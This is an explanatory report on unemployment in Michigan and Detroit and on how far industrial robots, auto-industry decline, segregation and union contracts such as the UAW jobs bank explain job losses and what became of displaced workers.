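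In 2000, Michigan's unemployment rate was 0.4 percentage points lower than the national rate, contrary to the headline of 24/7 Wall St.'s *For Almost 50 Years Michigan's Unemployment Rate Has Been Worse Than the US Average* (2023). By then, the Detroit Three had been welding most of their car bodies with machines for over a decade.

Unemployment then rose well before the financial crisis. In metropolitan Detroit it more than doubled, from 3.4 percent in 2000 to 7.2 percent in 2003, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' FRED series *Unemployment Rate in Detroit-Warren-Dearborn, MI (MSA)*. The state's rate, averaged over four quarters, stayed close to 7 percent from 2003 until the end of 2007, while the national rate fell below 5. Michigan entered the recession in December 2007 with 7.3 percent unemployment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *State unemployment rates,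 October 2009* (2009).

Over the next 21 months the rate rose another 8 points. It reached 15.3 percent in September 2009, 2 points above the next-highest state, Nevada, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *State unemployment rates in September 2009* (2009). The decline took much longer. In FRED's *Total Unemployed, as a Percent of the Civilian Labor Force for Michigan*, the four-quarter average peaked at 13.6 percent in early 2010 and did not fall below 7 percent again until early 2015. It reached a low of 3.7 percent in early 2024 and has since risen to 5.1 percent.

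Michigan's unemployment rate reached its highest level, 22.7 percent, in April 2020, the first full month of the pandemic. The pandemic caused this peak, not the auto industry or automation.

### Flint, Saginaw, Lansing and Kokomo

Towns that depended on one carmaker often fared worse than Detroit. In Flint, where General Motors began, more than a fifth of the labour force was unemployed at the worst point of the early 1980s slump. In mid-2009 the unemployment rate was about 20 percent in Kokomo, Indiana, a much smaller city with several Chrysler transmission plants. In Toledo, Ohio, where Chrysler builds Jeeps, the rate peaked in the low teens. Statewide unemployment in May 2009 was just over 10 percent in Indiana and nearly 11 percent in Ohio, compared with 14.1 percent in Michigan (The Washington Times, 2009).

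The next table compares Michigan areas in the same month of two years, using figures from the Michigan Department of Technology, Management & Budget's *Michigan regional jobless rates advance modestly in July* (2026).

| Area | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Detroit | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Saginaw | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Flint | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Lansing | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Grand Rapids | 5.0% | 4.3% |
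| Northeast Lower Michigan (rural) | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| Whole state | 5.7% | 5.4% |

Detroit was the only one of 18 areas where the unemployment rate rose over the year. July rates are hard to interpret in car towns because of temporary layoffs in auto-related industries. By October the Detroit rate had fallen to 5.1 percent, but no Michigan region had a higher rate.

Car making is clearly not the only thing that affects local unemployment. Lansing also builds GM cars, but it has the state government and a large university nearby. The rural northeast has few car plants but the same unemployment rate as Saginaw.

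Flint's unemployment rate of 5.8 percent is also lower than the city's history would suggest, partly because so many people have left. The city of Flint lost 18 percent of its population between the 2000 and 2010 censuses, and the city of Saginaw lost 17 percent.

### The city is not the metropolitan area

Detroit had 1.85 million people in 1950 and 714,000 in 2010. Its suburbs grew over the same period. In the 2000s the city lost 237,000 residents, a quarter of its population, while the rest of the metropolitan area gained about 81,000. Across the whole area, which the robot studies treat as one labour market, the population fell by only 3.5 percent in that decade.

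Factories began leaving Detroit long before industrial robots existed. After the Second World War, carmakers wanted single-storey plants with room for parking and railway sidings, and they found the land in the suburbs or in other states. Smaller companies such as Packard and Hudson closed their Detroit plants in the 1950s. In *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* (1996), the historian Thomas Sugrue counts 134,000 manufacturing jobs lost in the city between 1947 and 1963.

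Some of that loss did come from automation in the broader sense. In the early 1950s Ford moved engine production from its Rouge complex in Dearborn, just outside Detroit, to a new plant near Cleveland where automatic machines passed engine blocks from one cutting station to the next. According to Sugrue, employment at the Rouge fell from 85,000 in 1945 to 30,000 in 1960. But Ford automated the work and moved it at the same time, and the Rouge would have lost the engine jobs even if the Ohio plant had used older methods.

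White residents followed the jobs to the suburbs, helped by federal mortgage policy and new motorways. Lenders, estate agents and hostile neighbours kept most Black residents from moving there. The city's white population fell from about 1.5 million in 1950 to just over 400,000 in 1980, while its Black population rose from 300,000 to 759,000. The people left closest to the closed factories were therefore disproportionately Black, and jobs in suburban plants were hard to reach without a car.

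Sugrue reports that in 1960 unemployment in Detroit was 15.9 percent among Black workers and 5.8 percent among white workers. Among auto workers, the rates were 19.7 percent and 5.8 percent. These gaps existed before GM installed its first robot in 1961. Black workers had been hired later, so they had less seniority and were laid off first. Managers also often gave them the heaviest and dirtiest jobs, some of which were the first to be mechanised.

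The gap between Black and white unemployment remained after most of the industry's jobs had gone. In 2010 more than one in five Black workers in Michigan was unemployed, about twice the rate for white workers. The ratio was about the same nationally at the end of 1982, so it is not unique to the auto industry, but it means that any loss of jobs in Michigan hit Detroit harder than its suburbs.

At the 2009 peak, Detroit's unemployment rate was around 10 percentage points higher than the metropolitan area's, though city and suburban residents shared a regional job market and faced the same robots. Most of that difference must come from segregation, schooling, transport and the earlier departure of employers, so it would be a serious mistake to use the city's rate to measure the effect of robots.

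Detroit's monthly unemployment rate is also erratic. Officials celebrated a rate of 4.2 percent in April 2023, the lowest since the series began in 1990, according to WCMU's *Detroit's unemployment rates are at a lowest level in three decades* (2023). The rate had been about 1.5 percentage points higher in March. Arshad (2022) reported 7 percent for September 2022, then the lowest since September 2000, and a pandemic peak of 38 percent. The number of unemployed residents fell by a quarter between July and August 2025, so one good month is weak evidence of a trend.

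### The people the rate leaves out

About 66 percent of Michigan's adults had a job in 2000, and about 54 percent did in 2010. Over the same decade the participation rate, the share of adults who either have a job or are looking for one, fell from about 69 to 62 percent. More than half of the drop in employment therefore never appeared as unemployment. If participation had stayed at 69 percent with the same number of people in work, the unemployment rate for 2010 would have been:

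(69 − 54) ÷ 69 ≈ 22 percent

The official average for that year was 12.2 percent. The higher figure exaggerates hidden joblessness, because labor force participation was also falling nationally, by about 2 points, as the population aged and young people stayed in education longer. Adjusting for the national decline lowers the higher figure to about 19 percent.

Michigan's unemployment rate also leaves out people who lost their jobs and moved to another state. Michigan was the only state whose population shrank between the 2000 and 2010 censuses, falling by 0.6 percent while the country grew by 9.7 percent. Had it grown at the national rate, it would have had about a million more residents in 2010, though it had been growing more slowly than the country for decades. People also left during the first slump, when Gorwitz put out-migration at more than 100,000 people in 1981, over 1 percent of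 the population.

In July 2026 Michigan's unemployment rate was only 0.8 points above the national rate, but just 56.2 percent of the state's adults had a job, according to the Michigan Department of Technology, Management & Budget's *Michigan jobless rate decreases during July* (2026). Nationally, about 59 percent of adults had a job that summer. Michigan would only have matched that share even if every unemployed person in the state had found work, because just 59.1 percent of its adults were working or looking for work.

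The size of that gap is doubtful, however. The state's estimates imply that the labour force outside metropolitan Detroit shrank by about 7 percent in a year, with drops of between 6 and 8 percent in every region. In Flint, the number of employed residents supposedly fell by 5.2 percent while the number of payroll jobs rose by 1.5 percent. In metropolitan Detroit, the labour force grew by 35,000 between July 2025 and July 2026 in the seasonally adjusted series but shrank by 10,000 in the unadjusted one. Seasonal adjustment should make little difference when comparing two Julys, so a change in how the agencies estimate the labour force is a more likely explanation than a mass exit from work.

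Dividing the previous July's employment by the 2026 adult population gives a share of adults with a job of about 58 percent. Michigan's true share is probably 1 to 3 percentage points below the national share. Part of the gap arises because Michigan's population is older, and retired people count as adults without jobs.

### Who stops coming when robots arrive

Acemoglu and Restrepo found only weak signs that robots changed where people live. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022) looked at the question more closely in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*. They also predicted robot growth from local industries, and added a matching measure for Chinese imports. They followed the 722 commuting zones from 1990 to 2015, using better population counts.

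The table shows the effects of a typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation), which for robots is 0.72 robots per thousand workers. The two columns can be compared only on that basis. Employment and population changes are per decade, and the last two rows cover only 2000 to 2015.

| Effect on a commuting zone | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing employment | −1.4% | −5.4% |
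| Employment outside manufacturing | clear fall | no fall, perhaps a gain |
| Working-age population growth | −0.56 points | no clear effect |
| Number of people moving in | −1.8% | no clear effect |
| House prices | −2.6% | no clear effect |

Chinese imports reduced factory employment more than robots did, but only robots slowed population growth. Faber and colleagues think this is because robots also reduced employment in shops, construction and business services, while imports did not. Many of the lost service jobs would have gone to educated people, who move more readily. For each 1 percent fall in a group's employment, the number of people with at least some college education fell by 0.6 percent, and the number with less education fell by 0.27 percent.

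Cost savings may explain the difference between the two shocks. In the model, a company that buys much cheaper parts from China can use the savings to expand its design, sales and management, which need local services. If robots save it less, there is less expansion to make up for the factory wages no longer spent nearby. The estimates of cost savings come from other studies, so this explanation is plausible but not well tested.

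Fewer people moved in, by roughly four of working age for each robot, but displaced workers did not leave in larger numbers. That would make job losses from robots even harder to see in unemployment data, because an engineer who takes a job in Chicago instead of Lansing never appears in Michigan's figures. However, the fall in arrivals amounts to only 0.28 percentage points of population over a decade for each robot per thousand workers, while population growth slowed by 0.78 points. The two results use different data and periods, but something besides measured arrivals must account for most of the slowdown.

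A larger doubt about Michigan is that the study controls for manufacturing as a whole but not for car making, so it has the problem described in the previous section. People may have avoided Lansing and Flint because GM was losing customers, not because of robots. Adjusting for population trends between 1970 and 1990 halved the estimated effect of robots. The effect stayed clearly negative, but the adjustment cannot account for a decline in car sales that began later. The house-price result is even weaker evidence for Detroit because it covers the years of the subprime mortgage crisis.

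### From the plants to the city treasury

Michigan lost just over 800,000 payroll jobs between 2000 and 2010. Auto assembly and parts plants accounted for about 206,000 of them, or one in four. The rest were at other employers, including steel and plastics firms, builders, shops, restaurants and local governments. Some of these losses would have happened in any recession, but a state with growing car plants would have lost far fewer jobs.

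A large plant closure sets off roughly the same sequence of events everywhere. Suppliers lose orders within days. Laid-off workers spend less, at first out of caution and later because their unemployment benefits have run out. Those who leave try to sell their houses when few people are moving in. House prices in metropolitan Detroit fell by almost half from their 2005 peak to 2011, and owners who owed more than their houses were worth could not sell and move to where the jobs were.

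Falling employment and house prices then reduced local tax revenue. Detroit was unusually exposed because it taxed both property and wages. Its income-tax revenue fell by roughly 30 percent between 2002 and 2012. The state, short of money itself, cut the revenue it shared with the city by almost half. Detroit still had to provide street lighting, policing and snow removal across 139 square miles, an area laid out for nearly three times as many people, and pay pensions to workers hired when the city was larger.

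In July 2013 Detroit filed for bankruptcy with about $18 billion in debts and other long-term obligations, the largest American city ever to do so. More than half of this was for pensions, retirees' health care and related borrowing. Officials had put off dealing with these obligations for years, notably by borrowing $1.4 billion for the pension funds in 2005 and 2006 through a deal that became very expensive when interest rates fell. The city left bankruptcy in December 2014 after eliminating about $7 billion of what it owed, partly by cutting pensions and retirees' health care.

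Robots were at most a distant cause of Detroit's bankruptcy. The city could probably have carried its debts if it had not lost so many factories and residents since the 1950s. But the crash, the state's cuts and bad borrowing explain the timing of the bankruptcy better than any change on the assembly line does.

### What replaced the auto jobs

Auto making accounted for a quarter of Michigan's output in 1965, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, though that figure uses slightly different industry codes than later ones. Its share had fallen below a tenth by 2000, and health care overtook it in 2008. Auto making's share of all wages fell from more than 10 percent in 2001 to under 6 percent in the late 2010s, as jobs disappeared and average pay in the remaining jobs fell from $85,400 to $75,200 after inflation.

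Private education and health services, which include hospitals, clinics and care homes, added close to 200,000 jobs in Michigan between 2000 and 2019, more than the auto industry's net loss over the same period. The growth was steady because people need health care even in a recession, and it made the state less dependent on car sales.

Michigan would have gained many of these health care jobs even if its car plants had kept all their workers, because health care was growing nearly everywhere in the country, mostly as the population aged. The state also has fewer payroll jobs today than in 2000, about 4.5 million compared with 4.7 million. Many of the new jobs require a licence or a degree, or pay much less than an assembly plant, so laid-off plant workers seldom got them.

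The car industry helped bring unemployment down after 2009 as plants rehired workers. In 2021 Stellantis opened an assembly plant on Detroit's east side, the city's first new one in three decades. More recently, job growth has come from other sectors. In the year to July 2026, government added 14,000 jobs in Michigan and private education and health services added 6,000. Trade, transport and utilities lost 6,000, and so did professional and business services, which then added 5,000 in October.

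### How much of each peak could automation explain?

There were too few robots in 1982 to explain much of Michigan's unemployment rate of 16.5 percent. Industry estimates from the time put the number in the whole country at between 6,000 and 7,000. If half of them were in Michigan and each eliminated six jobs, Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure for local losses of every kind, the state would have lost about 20,000 jobs. In a labour force of 4.3 million, that would have added half a percentage point to the unemployment rate.

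Other machinery probably did more. Gorwitz attributed a quarter of the state's unemployment to the permanent loss of auto-related jobs, which is about 4 percentage points of the peak rate. He did not separate automation from lost sales, and the figure also includes outsourcing, so 4 points is a generous upper limit for the direct effect of machines. It excludes jobs lost at shops and services that lost customers as a result.

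Gorwitz also attributed part of the unemployment to growth in the labour force, a cause that later accounts of the slump tend to overlook. Each year about 175,000 young people reached working age in Michigan and 40,000 women entered the labour force, while only 85,000 workers retired or died. Not counting migration, the state needed about 130,000 more jobs each year to keep unemployment from rising, but it was losing jobs.

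Automation may have had more to do with how slowly the rate fell. Gorwitz expected automation to limit recalls to 35,000 workers even if sales rose strongly. Metropolitan Detroit still had 8 percent unemployment in 1990, but another recession was beginning that year, so not all of that unemployment was left over from the earlier one.

By 2009 there were many more robots, and the local studies allow a rough estimate of their effect on unemployment. The Detroit figure from the previous sections implies that by 2007, out of every 100 adults, robots had left one more unemployed and three more outside the labour force. If 65 of the 100 would otherwise have been in the labour force, with three of them unemployed, the unemployment rate rises from 4.6 percent (3 of 65) to 6.5 percent (4 of 62).

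So robots might account for about 2 of metropolitan Detroit's 17 points, and even that is probably too high. Before the recession, Michigan's unemployment rate was only about 2.5 points above the national rate, and the Detroit Three's loss of customers must explain a good part of that gap.

Michigan's unemployment rate rose 8 percentage points after December 2007 because credit became scarce and people bought fewer cars. Robots caused almost none of the increase. Carmakers facing bankruptcy were buying few robots, and automation is too slow to double a state's unemployment rate in under two years. The rate fell again as car sales recovered, even though the plants had more robots than before.

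The lasting effect of robots is more likely to be found among people who had stopped looking for work than in either unemployment peak. The same estimate implies that robots kept about three in every 100 Detroit-area adults out of the labour force by 2007. Statewide participation fell by 7 percentage points between 2000 and 2010, about 5 more than in the country as a whole. These figures cover different periods and places, and the estimate may include the effects of lost car sales.

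## What became of the workers whose jobs went?

Many of the people who lost out to automation in the auto industry were probably never hired by a carmaker, because a company can cut jobs by leaving posts empty when workers retire or quit. Existing workers were better protected because the United Auto Workers (UAW) spent decades bargaining for pay guarantees and buyouts. Those who did lose their jobs, usually because a plant closed or sales collapsed, often earned much less for years afterwards.

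### Cutting jobs without layoffs

Suppose a plant has 3,000 workers, and 4 percent of them retire, quit or die each year. New robots take over the work of 100 people a year. About 120 people leave in the first year anyway, so managers can hire 20 replacements and lay off nobody. After five years the plant has 500 fewer jobs, but a survey of displaced workers would find none there, because it counts only people who lost an established job because a plant closed, work disappeared or a position was abolished.

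In the German and Midwestern robot studies, too, the loss of factory jobs fell mainly on young people.

Attrition is too slow when sales collapse, so companies lay people off. Ford's hourly workforce fell by 46 percent between 1978 and 1982. At 4 percent a year, attrition would have taken about 15 years to make the same cut. Buyouts speed up attrition by paying people to leave.

### What the union won, and for whom

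The UAW reopened its contracts with Ford and GM early in 1982, when both companies were losing sales. *Collective bargaining in 1982* (Ruben, 1983) reports that the union gave up fixed wage increases and paid personal holidays, and let Ford delay cost-of-living rises. In return, Ford promised that for two years it would not close plants because of outsourcing, and that it would make every effort to handle future job cuts through attrition. GM agreed to reopen four of six plants it had recently closed.

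Both contracts also created a Guaranteed Income Stream for long-serving workers who lost their jobs. Ford's version required 15 years of service and GM's required 10. Ford's payments lasted until the worker could retire or turned 62, but only people laid off after the agreement took effect could claim them. Most of the roughly 100,000 hourly workers Ford had already shed got nothing from the program.

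Workers paid for these guarantees through concessions. *Schools Out Forever*, a training-journal article from the 1980s, values the 1982 concessions at $3 billion. John Russo, a labour scholar at Youngstown State University, put them at $5,500 per worker, compared with $640 received in profit-sharing.

The 1984 contracts dealt with automation directly. About 61,000 GM and Ford workers were still on layoff despite high production, and the union had obtained an internal GM document projecting further cuts as productivity rose. Union leaders decided that job security mattered more than large raises, according to *Modest labor-management bargains continue in 1984 despite the recovery* (Ruben, 1985). GM workers approved the deal by 138,410 votes to 102,528.

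The main innovation was the jobs bank. GM could no longer lay off workers with at least a year of service because of new technology, outsourcing, negotiated productivity improvements or the transfer of work between plants. These workers instead entered the bank, where they kept the pay rate of their last job and could retrain, fill in for others or move to another plant. The guarantee excluded layoffs due to falling sales, for which workers got only temporary benefits. GM and the union therefore had to decide why each job had disappeared, a problem researchers also face.

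GM had to spend no more than $1 billion over about six years, and Ford no more than $300 million. If a worker in the bank cost $45,000 a year in pay and benefits, GM's money would have supported about 3,700 people at a time, roughly 1 percent of its hourly workforce. When a plant had more people in the bank than it expected to have openings for, the companies could pay them to leave. Those aged 55 to 61 with 10 years of service could retire on an unreduced pension, and others received $10,000 to $50,000.

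The bank also weakened the financial case for automation, because a robot that replaced a welder saved no wages until the welder retired, took a buyout or filled a vacancy elsewhere. *Breaking the Bank*, an editorial in the manufacturing trade magazine *Assembly*, explains that the carmakers accepted the arrangement because they expected growth to bring idle workers back to the line. But the Detroit Three lost market share, and some workers spent long periods in the bank doing community service, studying or sitting in the factory. The Detroit News counted about 12,000 people in the banks of the Detroit Three and the parts maker Delphi in 2005.

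By then the jobs bank also took workers laid off for reasons other than technology or outsourcing. According to The Vindicator's *GM will eliminate jobs bank*, laid-off GM workers first received state benefits and company top-ups worth 72 percent of their take-home pay for 48 weeks, then entered the bank.

The UAW agreed to suspend the jobs bank in December 2008, according to Workforce's *UAW Agrees to Suspend Jobs Bank* (2008). Later that month, the federal government made ending it a condition of $17.4 billion in loans to GM and Chrysler. GM closed its bank on February 2, 2009, cutting the pay of the last 1,600 workers in it from nearly full wages to about 72 percent, according to Workforce's *UAW Agrees to Drop Jobs Bank at General Motors* (2009). Ford, which took no such loan, was still negotiating an end to its bank in late January, CNNMoney's *GM, UAW reach cost-cutting deal* (2009)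 reported.

By then, the jobs bank was attracting far more criticism than its size justified. At $28 an hour, wages for 1,600 people come to about $93 million a year, or half a percent of the loans.

### Lower pay for new workers, and money to leave

The 2007 contracts protected existing workers' wages by paying new workers less. The Economic Policy Institute puts the entry wage at $14.20 an hour, about 60 percent of the regular starting rate. Working 40 hours a week for a year, a new worker would earn about $29,500, nearly $20,000 less than at the regular rate. The lower wage could apply to at most 20 percent of the workforce. Once that limit was reached, those hired first would move up.

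Lower pay for new hires gave companies a reason to buy out workers whose jobs they intended to keep. In early 2008 GM offered buyouts to 46,000 people, more than half its factory workforce, partly to make room for lower-paid hires, according to KFF Health News' *GM To Offer Buyout to 46,000 Employees*. A count of buyouts therefore overstates how many jobs disappeared. The UAW won an end to the wage tiers in its 2023 strike, the Miami Herald reports.

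Ford made the most use of voluntary departures. Its hourly workforce fell from over 90,000 to about 40,000 in 2006 and 2007, and the Economic Policy Institute says that all 50,000 people who lost their jobs left through voluntary packages. Ford offered at least 14 of these packages. One provided $100,000 and six months of health cover. Another paid up to $15,000 a year in college tuition for four years, along with half pay and full benefits.

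The institute doesn't give the total cost, but it would have been $5 billion if everyone had taken $100,000. The college package could cost more per person, about $176,000 before benefits for someone who had earned $28 an hour.

These terms were generous, but the departures were not entirely voluntary, because Ford was closing plants and workers who refused a package risked a transfer or a later layoff. The institute's account also draws heavily on a book co-written by former Ford and union officials. Most of the auto jobs lost since 2000 were at parts makers, where few workers had comparable protection.

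### Earnings after a mass layoff

The standard study of displaced workers is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They used Pennsylvania payroll records from 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years. They compared those who left firms that had cut employment by 30 percent or more with similar workers who kept their jobs:

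earnings = worker's usual level + effect of the date + effect of time before or since displacement + unexplained part

Adjusting for each worker's usual pay accounts for lasting differences in skill, and adjusting for the date accounts for recessions that hit everyone. The remaining gap is between a displaced worker's pay and what that person would probably have earned without losing the job.

In a study of Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs, earnings started to slip about three years before the job ended, dropped sharply when it did, and then partly recovered. Six years after the job loss, they were still about 25 percent below the level expected had the workers kept their jobs. The study left out people with no recorded earnings in Pennsylvania for a whole year, including those who stopped working altogether, so the average loss among all displaced workers was probably larger.

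The buyouts of the 1980s were modest compared with a loss of that size. For an auto worker earning $28,000 a year, a 25 percent loss is $7,000 a year. The largest payment under the 1984 contracts would have covered about seven years of such losses, and the smallest less than a year and a half.

Laid-off workers lose much more in earnings when jobs are scarce. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over their careers if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Michigan's largest layoffs came when unemployment was far above 8 percent.

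Both studies measure the effects of mass layoffs at troubled employers, often in places where other employers are struggling too, rather than the effects of automation. When a growing plant automates a worker's job, the worker may simply move to another task.

### Linden, where the plant automated and stayed open

In *Farewell to the Factory* (1997), the sociologist Ruth Milkman studied a case more directly tied to automation. GM closed its assembly plant in Linden, New Jersey, in the mid-1980s to rebuild it, and reopened it with more than 200 robots, up from almost none. The plant then needed about a quarter fewer production workers, but more electricians and other skilled tradespeople. Roughly 1,000 people accepted GM's cash buyouts.

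Milkman surveyed and interviewed workers who left GM and workers who stayed. Most of those who left did not regret it, although many earned less than they had at GM. They had disliked the monotony and the foremen. Some had started their own businesses. Black workers generally did less well than white workers. Many who stayed were disappointed, because GM had promised them more say in how the plant was run but managers went on much as before.

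The contrast with Pennsylvania arises partly because people who choose a buyout often have somewhere else to go, whereas a mass layoff also removes people who don't. New Jersey also had a strong job market in the late 1980s. The Linden case shows that automation need not ruin the workers it makes redundant, but it is little guide to the effects of a compulsory layoff in Flint in 1982. It also doesn't cover the young people in New Jersey who might have been hired for the jobs that disappeared.

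### How much retraining helps

After the first slump, the Detroit Three and the UAW set up joint training funds, initially financed at 5 cents per hour worked. The Economic Policy Institute reports that over 90 percent of laid-off auto workers had new jobs within about two years. That figure is hard to believe for everyone laid off, since 61,000 people were still waiting for recall in 1984, and it may cover only those who took part in certain programmes. The funds were also small. Ford had about 117,000 hourly workers left, so its fund would have collected around $12 million a year, or about $120 for each job the company had cut.

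The Downriver project, in Detroit's suburbs, offered job-search help and classroom training to people laid off from local auto-related plants. It was one of the best-studied programmes of the time. In *Does Training Work for Displaced Workers?* (1990), the economist Duane Leigh concludes from an evaluation of the project that the classes added little to the effect of the job-search help.

Longer courses have produced better results. In 2005, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied the records of displaced workers in Washington State, some of whom had attended community college. A full academic year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women, and technical and scientific courses raised them most. For a man whose pay had fallen by 25 percent, a 9 percent gain would recover about a quarter of the loss.

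Studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers displaced by imports, have reached very different results depending on the comparison group. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica matched participants with other unemployed people and found that participants were earning less four years later. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared workers whose applications went, largely by chance, to more lenient or stricter government investigators. Workers with a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Hyman's design is more convincing because people who enrol in retraining may have worse prospects in ways that matching cannot detect.

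### Deaths after plant closures

Losing a job can also shorten a worker's life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter linked Pennsylvania earnings records to death records. Among long-serving men, death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after a mass layoff, and still 10 to 15 percent higher 20 years later.

Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues studied car plant closures in a 2020 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They followed 112 manufacturing counties near assembly plants from 1999 to 2016. In 29 of these counties, a plant in the same commuting zone closed. Five years after a closure, the affected counties had 8.6 more opioid overdose deaths a year per 100,000 adults aged 18 to 65 than counties where plants stayed open, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 14.6. Their overdose death rate was 85 percent higher than expected.

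The increase was largest among white men aged 18 to 34, at about 20 deaths per 100,000. Many of them were too young to have had long careers at the plant, so the increase may have come partly from the loss of jobs they had expected to get. County data don't show where anyone had worked, so they cannot confirm this. The closures were concentrated in only 10 commuting zones, and an early arrival of fentanyl in some of them could explain part of the increase.

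The study measures the effect of closures, so its results cannot be attributed to robots. *Death by Robots?* (2022), written by three of the same researchers with Rourke O'Brien as lead author, found that each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, this one may include harm from the Detroit Three's lost sales.

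### Robots and disability claims

Robots can also protect workers' health by taking over heavy or dangerous tasks. Altindag and colleagues tested whether this reduces applications for Social Security Disability Insurance, the federal benefit for people whose health prevents them from working. Using confidential records from 557 commuting zones, they compared the change in applications between 2004 and 2016 with the growth in robots. The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers.

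| Group | Change in applications per 100,000 people in the group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All aged 18-64 | −8.2 | 2.8 |
| Aged 18-34 | −6.0 | 2.8 |
| Aged 35-54 | −6.1 | 3.1 |
| Aged 55-64 | −13.4 | 4.4 |
| Men aged 55-64 | −9.4 | 6.7 |
| Women aged 55-64 | −16.7 | 3.1 |

The overall effect is a fall of about three-quarters of 1 percent. Since the average zone added 2.32 robots per thousand workers, Altindag and colleagues calculate that robots prevented about 35,000 applications a year. They value the prevented applications at $3.4 billion in expected benefits and Medicare costs, with a range of $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion. This saving is estimated from the cost of other applicants, not measured.

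Fewer injuries may partly explain the fall, but among people aged 55 to 64 it was clearest for women, who do less of the heavy work in car plants. Another possible explanation is that older people in these areas found it easier to keep a job. Their employment rate rose by about 0.28 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers.

Robots may not have caused the fall, which appears only when the comparison runs to 2015 or later, after car sales had recovered. The auto industry accounts for about 72 percent of the weight in the estimate, which rests on roughly two independent industry shocks. Altindag and colleagues controlled for changes in local auto employment, and the result barely changed. A rebound in car jobs alone is therefore a less likely explanation, but a wider recovery in car towns could still account for the fall.

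Altindag and colleagues' result also differs from that of Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found more people on disability benefits in exposed areas between 1990 and 2007. Both could be right, since Altindag and colleagues find that robots were associated with falling employment early in their period and rising employment later. A fall in total applications also doesn't mean that displaced workers were fine, because some may have moved onto disability benefits while a larger number of their neighbours stayed in work.

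### What the UAW wants in 2026

The union's president, Shawn Fain, began a new four-year term in October 2026 (UAW, 2026). *Artificial intelligence is the UAW's latest life-threatening crisis* (Haglund, 2026) reports that he wants workers to have a say in how carmakers use artificial intelligence, and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. At the union's convention in June, Fain argued that in a just society, "when workers create more value, they see more of the ..." But he did not set out specific bargaining demands on automation, according to the Miami Herald.

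A shorter working week would turn labour savings into free time instead of job cuts. If 100 people each work 40 hours a week and new machines reduce the work from 4,000 hours to 3,200, the company can keep 80 people on 40 hours or all 100 on 32. If weekly pay stays the same, the second choice leaves the wage bill unchanged, so the company has no labour savings to help pay for the machines.

The proposal depends on how fast productivity grows. Paying 40 hours' wages for 32 hours' work raises hourly pay by 25 percent. At the 4 percent yearly productivity growth that assembly plants achieved in the 1990s, output per hour would rise by that much in under six years. At the 0.3 percent yearly rate of 2019 to 2025, it would take more than 70 years. Auto workers also averaged 46 hours a week in October 2026, so many of them would give up overtime pay.

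Carmakers defend automation mainly on grounds of safety and competition. GM made that case in the dispute over cobots at Factory Zero, and Ford says its rebuilt Louisville plant will be its most automated in the world. Sam Fiorani of the research firm AutoForecast Solutions told the Miami Herald that a company that doesn't automate gives its rivals an advantage. In their replies in that report, the carmakers don't discuss how to divide the savings. Some in the industry have dismissed the 32-hour week as absurd, Haglund writes, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also proposed it.

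Profit-sharing, which dates from the 1982 concessions, already gives workers part of the gains. Ford paid $6,900 per worker for 2014, according to the Economic Policy Institute. The payment rises and falls with profits, whatever their source. Workers who have lost their jobs receive nothing.

The union's next chance to win more from all three companies is in 2028, when their contracts expire. Even a good agreement would leave out most of the industry. In *The UAW Needs a Strategy for the Future of Manufacturing*, a critique from the union's left, Rinberg (2026) puts non-union production at nearly two-thirds of the market and argues that the UAW still has no plan for parts makers. One parts maker, the seat manufacturer Lear, is opening a highly automated "dark" factory near Detroit to supply GM.

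## How good have forecasts of robot job losses been?

In the early 1980s, forecasts of how many American jobs robots would soon eliminate ranged from about 100,000 to millions. One of the most careful came from Hunt and Hunt (1983) at the W. E. Upjohn Institute, a labour research centre in Kalamazoo, Michigan. In *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, they predicted that the US would have 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990 and that these would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs. The country had only about 37,000 robots by then, so even this cautious forecast was too high. Michigan's newest forecasts cover auto employment to 2030 but don't estimate how many robots the plants will install.

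### From robots to jobs

A state committee on occupational information asked the institute how robots would affect Michigan's labour market, and Allan and Timothy Hunt later extended the work to the whole country. By displacement they mean that a job disappears, whether or not the worker leaves the company. Their calculation has two steps:

jobs eliminated = robots in use × workers replaced per shift × shifts per day

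share of an occupation eliminated = jobs eliminated ÷ jobs in that occupation at the start

They first estimated that the US had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982, which agrees with USITC figures (50,000 robots worldwide, 14 percent of them in the US). They then predicted how many robots each industry would use for each kind of work. For the auto industry they relied heavily on the companies' announced plans, allowing for about 25 percent variation. GM alone planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990. They forecast 15,000 to 25,000 robots in the auto industry and 35,000 to 75,000 in other factories. The lower figures are based on slow economic growth and the higher ones on a return to the post-war average.

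Robot makers and users told Hunt and Hunt that one robot replaced about one worker per shift. Hunt and Hunt assumed two shifts a day, so each robot eliminated two jobs. At that rate, 3,200 to 4,100 welding robots in the auto industry would replace 6,400 to 8,200 of the industry's 41,159 welders, or 15 to 20 percent.

| Auto industry workers | US jobs in 1980 | US share eliminated by 1990 | Michigan share eliminated by 1990 |
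|---|---|---|---|
| Welders | 41,159 | 15-20% | 15-20% |
| Painters | 13,556 | 27-37% | 29-40% |
| Machine operators | 80,725 | 12-20% | 8-14% |
| Assemblers | 175,922 | 5-10% | 5-10% |
| All operatives and labourers | 467,846 | 6-11% | 5-9% |

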